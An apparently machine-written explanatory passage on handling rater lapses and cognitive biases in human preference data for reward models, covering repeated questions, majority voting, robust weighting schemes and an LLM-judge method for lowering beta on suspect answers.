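The most direct remedy is to ask the same person the question again. Suppose our rater answers 10,000 pairs for which the model estimates a gap of 10. She contradicts the model about 100 times by lapsing and another 100 times on purpose, perhaps because those questions came from people writing safety leaflets, who need to know what the mixture does. Her first answers don't show which contradictions were lapses. If the developer repeats these 200 questions on another day, she will give the same answer to about 99 of the deliberate ones and to only one of the lapses. The repeats add 2% to the number of questions.

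Repeating a question to check for lapses works less well if the repeat comes immediately. If a rater's lapses come in spells of 20 questions, she will repeat about 47 of her 100 lapses when the question returns immediately, and only about two thirds of the repeated answers will be deliberate. Repeats also cannot reveal a misunderstanding, since a rater who wrongly thinks a mixture is harmless will say so twice.

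The developer can safely repeat questions only where the model predicts almost no errors. If she repeats only the safety pairs where the answer contradicts the model, and keeps the second answer, the fitted safety weight rises from 4.6 to 9.2, close to the true 10. If she does the same with the style pairs, where 27% of answers contradict the model through ordinary choice noise, the style weight rises from 1 to 2.5.

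Asking several other people can show that the model is wrong, but it can't distinguish a misclick from a minority view. If the model has the bleach question backwards, three more raters who each lapse on 2% of questions will all pick the safe answer 97% of the time, and the developer learns that the model is wrong. If they all side with the model, the first rater either misclicked or holds a minority view, and only she can check which. A developer who lets the majority settle the matter will treat every minority view as a mistake.

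Both remedies need access to people. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a setting in which the learner gets one label per episode and cannot ask again. Before seeing each answer, the learner gives less weight to comparisons about poorly understood features, where a false label could do the most damage. A surprising answer therefore counts as much as an expected answer to the same question. In the paper's simulations, this weighting reduced losses under four kinds of attack. The weighting also slows learning about anything unfamiliar, so the first few safety pairs would count for less even if the rater answered them all correctly.

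A developer can also limit the discount by using the lapse mixture but never letting the pull of a contradicting answer fall below a floor, say 0.1. If the model has a gap of 10 in the wrong direction, each correction then moves it more than 20 times as far as under the plain mixture. But the rater's lapses also regain some influence, and her fitted safety weight comes out at 6.9 instead of 10. No choice of floor avoids this trade-off, because a single misclick and a single sincere objection look the same in the data. R³M in effect has such a floor, at λ, so it ignores fewer people than trimming does but also removes less of the influence of lapses.

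### Lowering beta for suspect answers

A learner can avoid relying on its own surprise if it gets evidence from elsewhere. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model as a judge. For each comparison the judge estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a known cognitive bias, such as giving too much weight to the first number she saw. The learner then sets beta for that comparison to

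β = σ(k · (θ − D))

where θ is the value of D at which beta falls to one half and k determines how sharply it falls. Beta depends on the answer as well as on the question. A person who avoids the trap in a misleading question gets a high beta, and one who falls into it gets a low one.

This differs from a lapse term in two ways. A lapse term discounts an answer when the fitted gap makes it improbable, while this discount does not depend on the fitted reward. Lowering beta also keeps the exponential form of Boltzmann choice, so with beta at 0.5, a wrong answer at a gap of 20 still adds 10 units of log loss. If the judge misses a misclick, beta stays near 1 and the misclick keeps almost all its influence on the fit. The paper's judge looks for biases, and a slip of the finger is not one, so it might well miss the bleach misclick. The paper did not test for such slips.

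The paper's main experiment simulated people who chose the biased answer three times as often as the sound one. A Mistral model trained with a fixed beta then gave the sound answer to fewer than 2% of the test questions at each of four beta values. With the judge's betas it gave the sound answer to 67.6%, compared with 42.4% before any training. The gain depended on the judge, with the model's accuracy rising by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four on which the judge's accuracy was below 55%.

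The method can favor an answer that only one person in four chose. If the biased choices have a beta of 0.1 and the sound ones a beta of 0.9, the fitted reward puts the sound answer 1.7 ahead. At that gap, the formula gives the sound choice a probability of 82% and the biased one 46%, which add up to more than 100%. The method therefore does not model how people choose, and an analyst cannot judge it by how well it predicts their answers, as she could with a lapse rate.

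In these tests every question had a known right answer, so overruling the majority was correct. The paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism when a language model decides that people did not mean what they chose, but argues that its method intervenes only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That argument works much better for errors in judging probabilities than for a preference for blunt answers, which no experiment can show to be a mistake.
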